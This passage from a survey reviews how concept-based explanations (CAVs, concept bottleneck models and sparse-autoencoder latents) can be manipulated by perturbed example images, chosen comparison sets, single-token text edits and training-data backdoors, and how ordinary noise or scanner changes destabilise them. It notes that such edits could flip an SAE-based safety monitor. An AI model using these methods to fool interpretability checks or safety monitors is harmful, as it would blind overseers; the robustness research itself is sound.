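Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, call a concept's example images a single point of failure. They imagine an attacker who can read and overwrite these images and has a copy of the network, or at least of a similar one, but does not alter the network, the random images or the inputs. The attacker may want to make an important concept look unimportant. If "red" no longer seemed to matter to a stop-sign classifier, for example, its owners might stop trusting it. The attacker may instead want to make an irrelevant concept look important, such as "blue sky" for the same classifier.

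The main experiments used InceptionV1, a network that classifies everyday photographs, and sets of 40 images for a concept such as "striped". No pixel changed by more than 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 256 grey levels, so a person still sees stripes. In a 100-by-100-pixel image, such changes can add up to a distance of 100 × 8/255 ≈ 3.1, about eight times the radius of 0.38 in the smoothing example. A change that is hard to see can therefore lie far outside what a certificate covers.

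Brown and Kvinge fitted each CAV 70 times, each time against a separate set of 50 random images. Their score is the average sensitivity over a class rather than the share of positive sensitivities, so it reflects the size of an effect as well as its sign. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the scores in four layers were between 0.66 and 0.90 with the original images and between 0.17 and 0.44 with the altered images, a drop of 35% to 75%.

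They summarise this result as stripes no longer appearing important for zebras. The remaining scores are well above zero, but the method judges a concept by comparing its score with that of random images, so a score of 0.3 may or may not count as important. The result is clearer when the contrast images show related patterns. "Dotted" then scored far higher than "striped" for zebras in every layer they plotted.

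The researchers could also raise a concept's score. They altered images of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures so that the network's activations resembled those for honeycomb textures. All three concepts then scored higher for the class "honeycomb", and an analyst would have concluded that corgis matter for recognising honeycombs. The attacks' effectiveness varied between layers. For "scaly" and the class "green snake", the score barely fell in one layer and fell sharply in the next.

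Refitting the CAV does not expose the alteration, because all 70 fits use the same altered images and repeat the same error. The margins around the scores grew from at most 0.04 to as much as 0.11, but an analyst who never saw the original images has no smaller margin to compare with. Kim and colleagues had suggested checking a CAV by generating an image that matches it as closely as possible. Brown and Kvinge tried this, and the generated images still resembled the original concept, apart from strange colours. A better check would be to collect a second set of stripe images from another source, which takes only a few dozen images, and compare the two CAVs.

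The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which layer or network the analyst will examine. Images altered with one layer in mind often worked about as well on other layers. Images altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the score for stripes in MobileNetV2, a smaller network, and in a Vision Transformer, which has a very different design. The only exception was one of the five Transformer blocks tested. Brown and Kvinge call this transfer between designs moderate.

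The same altered images also disrupted faceted feature visualisation, which generates a picture of what activates a unit and uses a CAV to steer the picture towards a concept. On a measure of visual difference, two ordinary runs with different example images differed by 0.26, while the run with the altered images differed from them by 1.34 and 1.39.

Brown and Kvinge also added random noise to the images of stripes, which lowered the score in one layer from 0.90 to 0.62. They conclude that concept methods are brittle even without an attack. In the other three layers, however, the score fell only from 0.69 to 0.61, from 0.66 to 0.64 and from 0.68 to 0.67. In most layers, noise did far less damage than the deliberate changes.

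### Choosing what to compare the concept with

An attacker may be able to change an explanation without altering any pixels. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a CAV can depend strongly on the non-concept images, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily. When the CAV is computed from the difference of means, the average of the non-concept images has the same weight as that of the concept images. Suppose X-rays with bone spurs have mean activations of (3, 2). If the comparison images are other X-rays with a mean of (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0) and the CAV is (1, 0). If they are images of pure noise with a mean of (3, 0), the difference is (0, 2) and the CAV is (0, 1). For an X-ray with a gradient of (1, −1), the sensitivity is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. In practice, Kim and colleagues used random images, while Schnoor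 and colleagues used noise in several of their experiments.

Fitting the CAV another way may not help. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the recent method FastCAV always gives the same direction as the difference of means. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction if the penalty is strong and there are equal numbers of both kinds of image. Getting the same result with all three methods therefore adds little evidence for it.

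In the same paper's attack, the attacker chooses the vector directly, instead of the images, so that the sensitivities for several classes get the desired signs. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate this on one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, with histograms of the sensitivities for three classes and two choices of signs. They call it a worst-case scenario, report no success rate, and don't show that any set of images would produce such a vector. In a layer with thousands of activations, it would be surprising if no vector gave the desired signs for most inputs in three classes. The dependence on comparison images is better evidence of a practical weakness than the attack is, because whoever chooses those images can move the CAV.

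### Altering the image that needs explaining

Sinha and colleagues study the second target in CBMs, under their condition that the predicted label stays the same. This restriction can help an attacker avoid detection. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), which describes a similar attack on models that recognise classes absent from their training data, notes that a drop in correct class predictions may trigger security warnings.

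The attacker can have three goals. Erasure removes one concept from the original explanation. Introduction adds concepts that were not in it. Confounding does both, to make the explanation as different as possible from the original.

Sinha and colleagues tried these attacks on three datasets. The first contains handwritten digits with twelve concepts. Ten just name the digit ("is a 4"), and the other two record straight and curved lines. The second contains photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The third is the knee data with its ten findings. These findings are numbers rather than yes-or-no values, so the researchers counted an erasure as successful if it changed the value by more than 2, which they believe could significantly alter a diagnosis. They did not test introduction attacks on the knee data because every finding already has a value.

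The table gives their results for models trained in five ways. Hybrid training fits only the concept part g during the first half of training and both parts during the second half. The last two rows are for models defended by adversarial training. Jaccard similarity compares the bird concepts reported before and after a confounding attack, so a low value means the attack succeeded. For the knees, a large change means the attack succeeded.

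| Training | Digits: concepts erased | Birds: concepts erased | Knees: findings erased | Birds: Jaccard similarity after confounding | Knees: average change after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.0058 |
| Adversarial, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.0019 |

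Without a defence, an attacker who targets a particular concept succeeds about half to two thirds of the time. Perturbations that did not target concepts erased at most 4% of them, so an attacker has to search for the perturbations that cause these failures. A Jaccard similarity of 0.20 means that if the model reports 30 concepts before the attack and 30 after it, only 10 of the 50 distinct concepts appear in both sets.

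Introducing new concepts was easier on digits than on birds. In the jointly trained models, the attack added new concepts equal to 114% of the original number for digits and 33% for birds. The 114% figure is less serious than it seems because a digit has only two or three concepts to begin with.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training does. They expected this because joint training can tie a concept to features that merely help predict the label. The erasure results support their conclusion on all three datasets, but the confounding results on the knee X-rays contradict it. In that test, findings changed by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and 0.57 in the joint one, and the smallest change was also larger in the sequential model (0.35 against 0.13). Sequential training was therefore more vulnerable to attacks on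 the whole explanation in the dataset with the highest stakes, which the paper doesn't discuss. To choose between the two methods from these results, a hospital would have to decide which attack worries it more.

The knee results also show that one finding is easier to change than all ten. An attack on a single finding changed it by more than 2 in over half of the cases, while an attack on all ten changed them by about 1 or less on average. A single large error, such as a false bone spur, may matter more to a patient than small errors in all ten findings.

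It is hard to tell how visible the perturbations were because the units of their limits are unclear. Sinha and colleagues limit them to 0.2 for birds, 30 for digits and 10 for knees, and their formulas assume pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, 0.2 corresponds to 51 of 255 grey levels, more than six times the limit in Brown and Kvinge's experiments, while changes of 30 or 10 are impossible. If the last two limits refer to a scale of 0 to 255, they correspond to about 0.12 and 0.04 on the scale of 0 to 1. The researchers describe the changes as imperceptible, but the unclear units also make their success rates hard to compare with those of other studies.

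The tests also cover only images that the model handled fairly well. Out of 500 random test images per dataset, the researchers skipped those with a wrong label or poor concept predictions. For the knee X-rays, poor meant a concept error of 0.6 or more. This rule may have excluded quite a few, since the models' average error was between 0.53 and 0.58.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the reverse attack, a search for images that look the same and give the same concept predictions but a different label. A CBM can be vulnerable to this because f takes exact concept values as input, while a user may see only whether each concept is present. For example, if the value for "bone spur" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the label can change while the screen still lists the bone spur as present.

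### Training a concept bottleneck model to resist

Sinha and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training as a defence. During training, it repeatedly creates perturbed copies of the images that make the concept predictions worse, and teaches the model to predict the correct concepts for those copies as well. Combined with hybrid training, this cut successful erasures to 18% for digits, 23% for birds and 1% for knee X-rays.

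The improvement for the knees is larger than the paper reports. The average change is 0.0019 in the defended model and 0.70 in the hybrid model without the defence, about 370 times as large. The paper instead compares 0.0019 with 0.35, which is the smallest change in the sequential model rather than an average, and describes the difference as two orders of magnitude.

The defence is much less complete for birds. A confounding attack left 31% of the original concepts in place in the jointly trained model and only 61% in the defended model. The two tables that report introduction attacks on the defended bird model also give different figures for what seems to be the same setting, with 23% new concepts in one and 7% in the other.

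The defence also reduces accuracy. On birds, the share of wrong labels rose from 19% with ordinary joint training to 28%, and the share of wrong concepts from 13% to 18%. Sequential training got only 7% of concepts wrong. For the knees, the error in the grade rose from 0.38 to 0.45, while the error in the findings fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The defended model therefore did not become stable by reporting nearly the same findings for everyone, because that would have made the error in the findings larger. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of standard and defended models as similar, which is fair for the digits but not for the birds, where the defended model misidentified nine more in every hundred.

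It is uncertain whether these gains would survive a determined attacker. The searches used the defended models themselves, but they were the same kind used against the undefended models and made no attempt to get around the defence. Such a search may fail because small changes to the image really have little effect on the concepts, or because the defended model's gradients mislead the search even though damaging changes exist. The knee results are consistent with both explanations. When the size limit doubled from 10 to 20, successful erasures rose from 62% to 74% in the undefended model but stayed at 1% in the defended one. On birds, they rose from 23% to 36% in the defended model as the limit grew from 0.2 to 0.5, which is the more usual pattern. Searches that don't rely on the model's gradients, or perturbations made for a different model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

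### Making concept activation vectors harder to move

Few methods for steadier CAVs deal with the attacks above, though many are described as "adversarial" or "robust". In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) mainly address variation between random seeds. They alter the concept images and the random images slightly so that the two groups lie further apart in the activation space, and then average ten fits. They measure success by using the CAV to retrieve test images that contain the concept. With "fins" as the concept and sharks as the images to find, an ordinary CAV in VGG16 retrieved 18% on average over 50 seeds, and their version retrieved 77%. For cats' tails, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

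Much of the added stability may come from averaging. Averaging ten independent fits should reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √10, from 20.9 to 6.6, almost exactly what the paper reports. The same calculation gives 3.5 for fins, and the paper reports 3.4. If the ordinary CAVs came from single fits, as the description suggests, the altered images mainly contributed to the higher retrieval rate. The tables also probably contain a copying error, since the results for cats' fur are identical in every digit for two networks.

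Soni and colleagues evaluated their CAVs on test images that an attacker had altered to get the wrong label. Their CAVs stayed more closely aligned with these images than ordinary CAVs did. They did not alter the concept examples, so the test does not show whether their method would resist Brown and Kvinge's attack.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) did test against that attack. Because TCAV scores for the same concept vary a great deal between layers, its method compresses the CAVs from all layers, merges them into one global vector and translates this vector back into a CAV for each layer. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

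That number is less impressive because the training explicitly penalises differences between layers. When He and colleagues removed the part of the training that keeps the new vectors similar to the original CAVs, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, making them almost perfectly consistent but uninformative about the concept.

The case study on attacks alters images of dots so that they act like stripes in one layer. The ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, so a pattern that zebras don't have appeared to matter for nearly every zebra. With the global vector, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the global one from 0.37 to 0.53. The global method reduced the increase by three quarters in the attacked layer but by less than half on average, and its average still crossed 0.5. Merging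 the layers weakens a false signal in one layer but also spreads some of it to the others.

He and colleagues argue that their method is inherently more robust because it draws on many layers. Their evidence is weak because it covers only one concept, one class and one network. The attack was also designed for ordinary CAVs and targeted a single layer. An attacker who knew about the global vector would target all the layers that feed into it. Brown and Kvinge had already found that changes made for one layer often work on others.

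A third proposal, *α-TCAV*, smooths the score instead of the vector. It comes from the same five researchers who described the attack on comparison images, and it replaces the count of positive sensitivities with a function that changes gradually around zero. With one setting, a single CAV gives the same average score as many CAVs combined, with no more variance. This should help with inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. But the method addresses variation between samples, and an attacker who shifts the whole CAV still shifts the smoothed score.

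Nothing in these three studies protects the example images from tampering. Ordinary file security provides some protection. If an analyst stores a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, she can detect any later change, even to a single pixel. She can't use it to detect changes made before she received the images.

### Attackers in a hospital, a vehicle and an audit

All these experiments altered digital files, and most gave the attacker a copy of the network. How worrying the results are depends on who could get such access and would gain from using it.

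Sinha and colleagues imagine someone in a hospital raising the value for a bone spur so that a patient receives expensive medicine or unnecessary surgery. A clinic that earns money from operations could have such a motive. It would need the model or a good substitute, and a way to change the file between the scanner and the network. Someone with that much access could often do something simpler, such as replacing the X-ray with another patient's or editing the report. A perturbation has the advantage that the image and the grade still look normal. But a radiologist who examines the image will see no bone spur, so the attack works only if people trust the displayed findings more than the X-ray. Software could catch many such attacks on bird images, because all members of a species have the same concepts in the dataset, but not on knee X-rays, because findings vary within a grade.

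Two other kinds of attack need access to the inside of the system or to its training data. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) looks for the smallest change to a CBM's concept values that changes its label, and proposes a training method that makes the necessary change larger. An outsider can rarely edit those values, but a radiologist does so in every intervention, and a mistake could have the same effect as an attack. *CAT* (2024) describes an attacker who tampers with the concept labels in the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a particular combination of concepts appears. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that such hidden triggers could be much easier to discover in a CBM than in networks whose explanations use typical image patches, because people can compare named concepts with the image. This protection depends on how carefully people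 check the concepts, and a hospital that buys a finished product will probably leave the checking to the vendor.

An outsider attacking a vehicle's detector can usually alter the scene but not the image file. A perturbation on a poster or a jacket would have to survive changes in distance, angle and light, and none of the experiments described here tested that. Such an attacker would also have little reason to change only the explanation and keep the detection correct, since engineers read concept explanations later, in the laboratory, and no one reads them while the car is moving. A more plausible weak point is therefore a public collection of example images that several manufacturers use to study their detectors. Brown and Kvinge identify this kind of shared use as the reason a small change could have wide effects. A manufacturer might also want to alter recorded images after an accident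 to make the explanation of a missed pedestrian look more favourable. Investigators could prevent this by securing the original recordings.

Manufacturers can also use deliberate perturbations to improve a network. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) searches for changes that make a network break a stated rule about concepts, then retrains the network on the altered inputs. For a pedestrian detector, such a rule might be that a head above a torso means a person. The paper reports competitive robustness and better correction of biases in vision and language models.

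The audit is the most realistic setting for an attack on the examples. If the provider of the knee network also supplied the auditor with images of the clinic's marker, it would have everything Brown and Kvinge's attacker needs, namely the network, write access to the images and a strong interest in a clean result. It could make the marker seem unimportant without changing the network, and repeated runs would reproduce the false result. It could also leave the images alone and choose comparison X-rays that give the result it wants. Bordt and colleagues warn about this freedom of choice, and using it would be harder to call fraud than altering the images.

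An auditor can remove most of these opportunities by collecting both sets of images herself and keeping them secret until the provider hands over the final network. She would still have to make sure the hospitals use that same network.

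## Small and ordinary changes: one word, image noise, another hospital

Most changes to an input involve no attacker. One doctor writes "marked narrowing" in a report where another would write "severe narrowing", an image picks up noise, or a hospital buys a new scanner. A system's operator can't prevent such changes, so its concept explanations have to remain stable under them.

### One replaced token

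Li and colleagues tested SAEs with both deliberate and ordinary changes, in experiments published at a computational-linguistics conference in March 2026. They used two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3. The short texts included harmful and harmless instructions, business and sports headlines, positive and negative reviews, and sentences about the arts and the sciences. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts. They replaced one token of the first text, or added one at the end, and searched for the token with the largest effect.

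The main measure is overlap, the share of the most active latents that two texts have in common. A one-token change could reduce a text's overlap with its original to roughly 20–30%. The unrelated pairs had started with an overlap below 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma model), so by this measure an altered text was about as different from its original as two unrelated texts are from each other. When the search instead aimed to make a text resemble the unrelated one, a one-token change nearly doubled their overlap.

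The researchers also picked five latents at a time and tried to switch each one on or off. They succeeded for over 60% of the selected latents, and for about 90% when switching off. The successes included latents with clear, consistent descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. They consistently failed only when switching on the latents with the lowest values, probably because many of those never activate for any text.

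These rates are averages over all positions in a text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better. But some headlines have only five tokens, so one new token could change the meaning enough to justify different latents.

### Whether the language model's activations changed too

The latents could change because the language model processed the altered text differently, or because the SAE turned a tiny difference in the activations into a large one. The second could happen in the Gemma SAEs because a latent stays at zero unless its raw score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the score drops from 1.02 to 0.98, the latent disappears from the explanation even though the activations have barely changed.

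To separate the two possibilities, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property from the activations. Each probe was trained to detect the general topic of its dataset, such as whether an instruction was harmful, and was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. The share of misses rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on 600 altered texts per probe, and it did not rise at all in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks leave the model's own representations largely intact, which would mean the fragility is mainly in the SAE. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites the result with this interpretation.

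The probes support a narrower conclusion because each tested for one broad topic, and evidence for a topic is usually spread over the whole sentence. If changing one token turns an instruction about poison into one about explosives, "harmful" is still the correct label, but the activations should differ and so should the latents. The comparison also uses a probe for the activations but overlap for the latents. Training the same kind of probe on the latents would be fairer.

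In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested ordinary changes to prompts. They trained probes on sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts, then added irrelevant sentences, changed the formatting or replaced words. Some of these changes replaced about half of the active latents, but the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change. The latents as a group therefore still carried the broad topic, even though many of the individual latents that a person would read had changed.

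### Synonyms and the weakest latents

For their second control, Li and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the selected latents switched on or off. They conclude that SAE representations are not robust even without an attacker.

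In the second result, only the failure to switch latents off is informative. A synonym did not switch off the most active latents, although the deliberate search switched off most of the latents it targeted. The latents that a synonym failed to switch on had the lowest values, and even the search could not switch those on. So a synonym changed about 30% of the list without removing any of the strongest entries, which suggests that the losses were mostly among weak latents.

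Overlap exaggerates such losses because it counts every latent equally. Suppose a text activates three latents strongly, with values of 9, 7 and 6, and seven others weakly, at 0.3 each. Changing one word to a synonym replaces three of the weak latents with other weak ones. The overlap falls to 70%, but the lost latents accounted for only 0.9 of a total activation of 24.1, or less than 4%. Overlap also treats related latents as completely different. If a latent for "live music" replaces one for "jazz concerts", overlap still falls, although a reader might hardly notice the difference.

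Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, provide evidence that weak latents are more likely to disappear. When they paraphrased texts, 94.1% of the TopK SAE latents closest to the cutoff for the top k disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

If software lists the five most active latents, a user would therefore probably see much the same names after a word is replaced with a synonym, perhaps in a different order. After an attack, the list could be very different. In one example from Li and colleagues, only two of the original top five remained.

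Someone who monitors a single latent has less reason to be reassured. Huang and colleagues found that latents active at least half the time almost always survived a paraphrase, but such latents reveal little about any particular text. Rare latents, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, survived much less often, at an average rate of 64.5% with 32 latents active at once and 49.7% with 128. The SAE reconstructed the activations better with 128, so a developer who judges it by reconstruction alone would choose the less stable setting. Changing the training objective raised the survival rate of rare latents by about nine percentage points.

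In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model writes new texts similar to those that activate a latent, and the latent's score is the share of these new texts that activate it. Some latents score poorly despite having an obvious meaning. The label "bone spur" is misleading if the latent activates on only half of the reports that mention a bone spur, even if it never activates on other reports.

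### Added sentences, templates and adjectives

Replacing a word with a synonym is a mild change. Mei and Ma used 1,000 prompts to compare the effects of six kinds of ordinary change on 27 SAEs for eight language models. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the latents active before and after each change, with examples from their paper.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Jaccard similarity |
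|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 |
| Punctuation added | A comma in mid-sentence | 0.69 |
| Instruction added | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 |
| Label added | "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Distracting note added | A remark that the answer may involve bicycles | 0.36 |

Jaccard similarity is stricter than overlap. If both texts have the same number of active latents, an overlap of o corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of o / (2 − o), so an overlap of 70% becomes 0.54. Replacing a word therefore changed the active latents less here than a synonym did in the experiments of Li and colleagues, even though "Olivia" and "Maya" are different people. One reason may be that the two studies read the latents at different points. Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence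 is about" to each text and read the latents at the end, where the effects of a change can accumulate. Mei and Ma read them at the end of a phrase that the change had left intact. These language models process text from left to right, so replacing a word after that phrase could not have affected the result.

For a deployed system, the "Prompt:" label is the most worrying entry in the table. It adds nothing to the request, yet adding it switched off about half of the previously active latents. Software often adds such labels automatically, so a vendor's template update can change the explanations for all prompts at once, even if the language model, the SAE and what people type stay the same.

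The changes are systematic. Mei and Ma selected latents that had repeatedly moved in one direction, and these moved in the same direction 95% of the time on new versions of the prompts. A developer could therefore measure the effect of a template in advance and correct for it. In the tests with harmful prompts, resetting about 20 latents to their values for the unchanged prompt reversed 72% of the probes' errors. This correction requires the unchanged prompt, which a developer has when the change is a known template but not when a user adds an irrelevant sentence.

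Despite the high AUROC, between 4.2% and 9.5% of the probes' decisions changed in these tests. At these rates, a safety monitor that handled 10,000 prompts a day would change its decision on 420 to 950 of them because of irrelevant changes in wording or formatting.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a change that adds a little meaning. They put up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun and checked which latents were active at the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents disappeared, and more did so as adjectives were added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay and some for "yellow" to join them. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, where a new latent can enter only if another leaves, but the SAEs in their main experiment had no such limit.

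Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers, about 60% of them in the middle of the network. Of these, about 80% had raw scores near zero at the noun, so the evidence for the concept had faded rather than turned negative. The network may already have used the information by then. An SAE covers a single point in the computation, so a concept missing there may still have influenced the output. Bolik and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to paraphrases, which are meant to leave the meaning unchanged.

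### Noise, blur and weather in photographs

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) measures how concepts change under ordinary image corruption. Its CBM does not need images labeled with concepts. A language model proposes the concepts, and a pretrained network places images and phrases in a shared space. Each concept occupies a cone in this space, wide for general concepts such as "animal" and narrow for specific ones, and is active if the image falls inside its cone. The space is hyperbolic, which means it is curved and has more room for branching hierarchies than flat space. The baseline is a CBM that uses flat space and scores each concept by the angle between image and phrase.

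The researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to small everyday photographs. They calculated the Jaccard similarity between the concepts active for the clean and corrupted versions of each image. At the mildest of five levels, the baseline's similarity fell as low as 0.3 on some kinds of noise, while the hyperbolic model's was 0.3 higher than the baseline's on average. The hyperbolic model's similarity stayed above 0.7 even at the harshest level. Two explanations of 20 concepts each share about nine concepts at a similarity of 0.3 and about 16 at 0.7.

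That is a large improvement, but part of it may come from less informative concepts. "Animal" can remain detectable in noise that hides "orange fins", so a model that activates more general concepts will score better for that reason alone. Uyterlinde and colleagues reduce this effect by removing roughly the most general fifth of the concepts. They also make the baseline report the same average number of concepts, so that neither model benefits from a longer list. A further check would be to compare the explanations for clean images of unrelated objects. If these had a similarity of 0.5, a value of 0.7 for two versions of the same photograph would be much less impressive.

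Like other stability tests, this one does not check whether the concepts are correct, and a model can score well by ignoring a real change. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which CBMs still reported a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it. Heavy blur can hide a small detail just as completely, so a low score at the harshest levels does not always indicate a fault.

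Uyterlinde and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had standardised a measure of explanation stability for CBMs. The field had not agreed on one, but measures already existed. Sinha, Huai and colleagues used Jaccard similarity in 2022 to compare a CBM's concepts before and after an attack. Sinha and Zhang also list a vulnerability measure, based on the reduction in uncertainty, that Rasheed and others proposed in 2024. Uyterlinde and colleagues' newer contribution is to apply a known measure to ordinary corruption instead of deliberate attacks.

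### Images from another hospital or scanner

Moving a network to another hospital changes many things at once, such as the scanner, its settings and the patients, and can severely affect the predicted labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested networks on chest X-rays from datasets they were not trained on and found consistently poor results. One network that had been the best on its own dataset detected only 0.1% of the positive cases in another. Its F1 score, averaged over classes, was still 0.286, which understates how badly it failed.

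In the study, AUROC fell much less than F1. AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the images, while F1 also depends on the threshold for calling an image positive. The networks could often still rank the X-rays fairly well, but the threshold no longer suited the new images.

The same thing could happen to the concepts in a CBM. Suppose that at the first hospital, two knees with bone spurs score 0.7 and 0.6, two knees without them score 0.4 and 0.3, and the model reports a spur at 0.5 or above. At the second hospital, the scanner produces softer images and every score falls by 0.25, to 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The knees with spurs still score higher than those without, but "bone spur" no longer appears in any explanation. A technician could fix this with a new threshold if someone has marked the spurs on some local X-rays. If the grade depends on the scores themselves, it will also be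 too low until someone corrects the scores.

Other failures are harder to repair. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast-cancer screening, cites evidence that networks can rely on features of a site that are unrelated to the disease. It also cites work showing that patterns specific to a dataset can remain detectable after researchers process all images the same way. A unit labelled "bone spur" might therefore partly encode the hospital, and a new threshold would not remove that dependence.

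There is less evidence on concept accuracy. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) calls the shift in concepts on unfamiliar medical images a critical concern for CBMs. It adds that correcting the concept values by hand takes specialist knowledge and does not reliably improve predictions across datasets. This weakens one of the main arguments for CBMs in medicine, that doctors can correct them, because doctors would most need to do so on unfamiliar images.

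*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a more favourable result for photographs of the retina. The researchers took examples of concepts such as soft exudates, which are pale patches on the retina, from one dataset. They used these examples to fit concept directions in two networks, one trained on the same dataset and one trained on a different dataset. The directions detected the concepts about equally well in both networks, which the researchers interpret as robustness to a change of data. But only the networks' training images changed, since the concept examples came from the same dataset in both cases. The result shows that both networks represent the concepts in some form. A hospital would also need to know whether a direction fitted on one clinic's photographs detects exudates in another's.

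A hospital that considers buying a CBM should ask for concept accuracy and label accuracy on the same outside images, because either can fail alone. Errors in two findings can cancel and leave the grade correct. The model can also report every finding correctly and give a grade that counts as wrong because the second hospital's radiologists grade more strictly. The first hospital would not see either problem in its own use of the model.

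### How often ordinary changes matter

An attack needs someone with access and a motive, whereas ordinary changes can affect every input. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 knee X-rays a year. If an attacker alters ten of them and succeeds with 60% of those, six explanations are wrong. If a new scanner changes one finding in 2% of the X-rays, 400 explanations are wrong. The scanner is probably the larger problem for most hospitals, although a single attack may do more harm because the attacker can choose the patient and the finding.

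Ordinary changes are also easier to detect. If the share of knees with reported bone spurs drops from 30% to 10% in the week after the scanner arrives, a simple chart will show the drop, provided the hospital charts the findings as well as the grades. Ten altered X-rays would not visibly change such a chart.

For a safety monitor that reads SAE latents, the attack results of Li and colleagues are more relevant than their synonym test, because a hostile user can easily keep rewording a request.

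Tests of ordinary change are still narrow. The texts were mostly single sentences, although a medical report or legal file may run to many pages. Software applied the image corruptions one at a time, while a move to another hospital changes both the scanner and the patients. Younger patients with sports injuries, for example, may show combinations of findings that were rare in the training data. Testing the concepts on these patients requires radiologists to mark each finding, and radiologists at two hospitals may disagree about what counts as a bone spur. Some of the apparent loss in concept accuracy would then come from inconsistent labeling.

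A hospital can avoid that last problem by comparing the lists of findings for patients who happen to need X-rays on both the old and the new scanner within a few weeks. Their knees will hardly have changed, so the two lists should agree, and the hospital can check this without anyone marking bone spurs.

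## Whether robust predictions and stable concepts go together

In a CBM, stable findings limit how far the grade can move, but we can infer little about the findings from a stable grade. Checking the findings' stability therefore requires comparing them separately, even though hospitals already record grades and standard software can test whether a network's grades are robust.

### What stable findings guarantee

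Let c and c′ be the findings a CBM reports for an X-ray and for a slightly altered copy. If the label function f has Lipschitz constant L, then

|f(c) − f(c′)| ≤ L · ‖c − c′‖

A change of size d in the findings therefore moves the score by at most L·d. Suppose f adds two findings with weights (1, 1). Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, √2 ≈ 1.41. In the X-ray example used for the formal criteria, the findings went from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6), a distance of 0.5, so the score could have moved by up to 0.71. It moved by 0.1, from 1.1 to 1.2, because the 0.3 drop in one finding offset most of the 0.4 rise in the other.

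When changes in the findings offset each other completely, the score stays the same even though the findings are unstable. With the same weights, (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for another both give a score of 1, although the first means a clear bone spur and hardly any narrowing, and the second means the reverse. If a model computes a single score as a weighted sum of ten findings, the findings can change in nine independent directions without affecting the score. A bird classifier has a score for each of 200 species, so most changes in the concepts affect some score, but the label stays the same until another species has the highest score.

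The lead also determines how far the concepts can move without changing the label. If the top class leads by m and each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, moving the concepts by a distance d lowers the top score by at most L·d and raises any other score by at most L·d. The label therefore can't change while d is less than m/(2L), which is 0.21 when m = 0.6 and L = 1.41.

This protection is weak if f is steep. With L = 100, a change of 0.01 in the findings, which a radiologist would not see on her screen, can move the score by 1. The bound also requires the label to depend only on the concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe CBM variants that reduce concept leakage by adding a side channel, which carries information from the image directly to the label. In such a model the label can change while every concept stays the same. Similarly, the output of an ordinary network can change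 while the component of its activations along a fitted CAV stays the same. If the activations go from (5, 1) to (5, 9) and the CAV is (1, 0), that component stays at 5, however strongly the output responds to the second activation.

For a CBM that grades two nearly identical X-rays of one knee, there are four possible combinations:

| Grade | Findings | What it means for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
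| Stable | Stable | She can treat the findings as the model's reasons, though they may still be wrong. |
| Stable | Unstable | The grade looks dependable, but the reasons are not, and nothing in the grade warns her. |
| Unstable | Stable | The grade is close to a cut-off or f is steep. She can still use the findings to grade the knee herself. |
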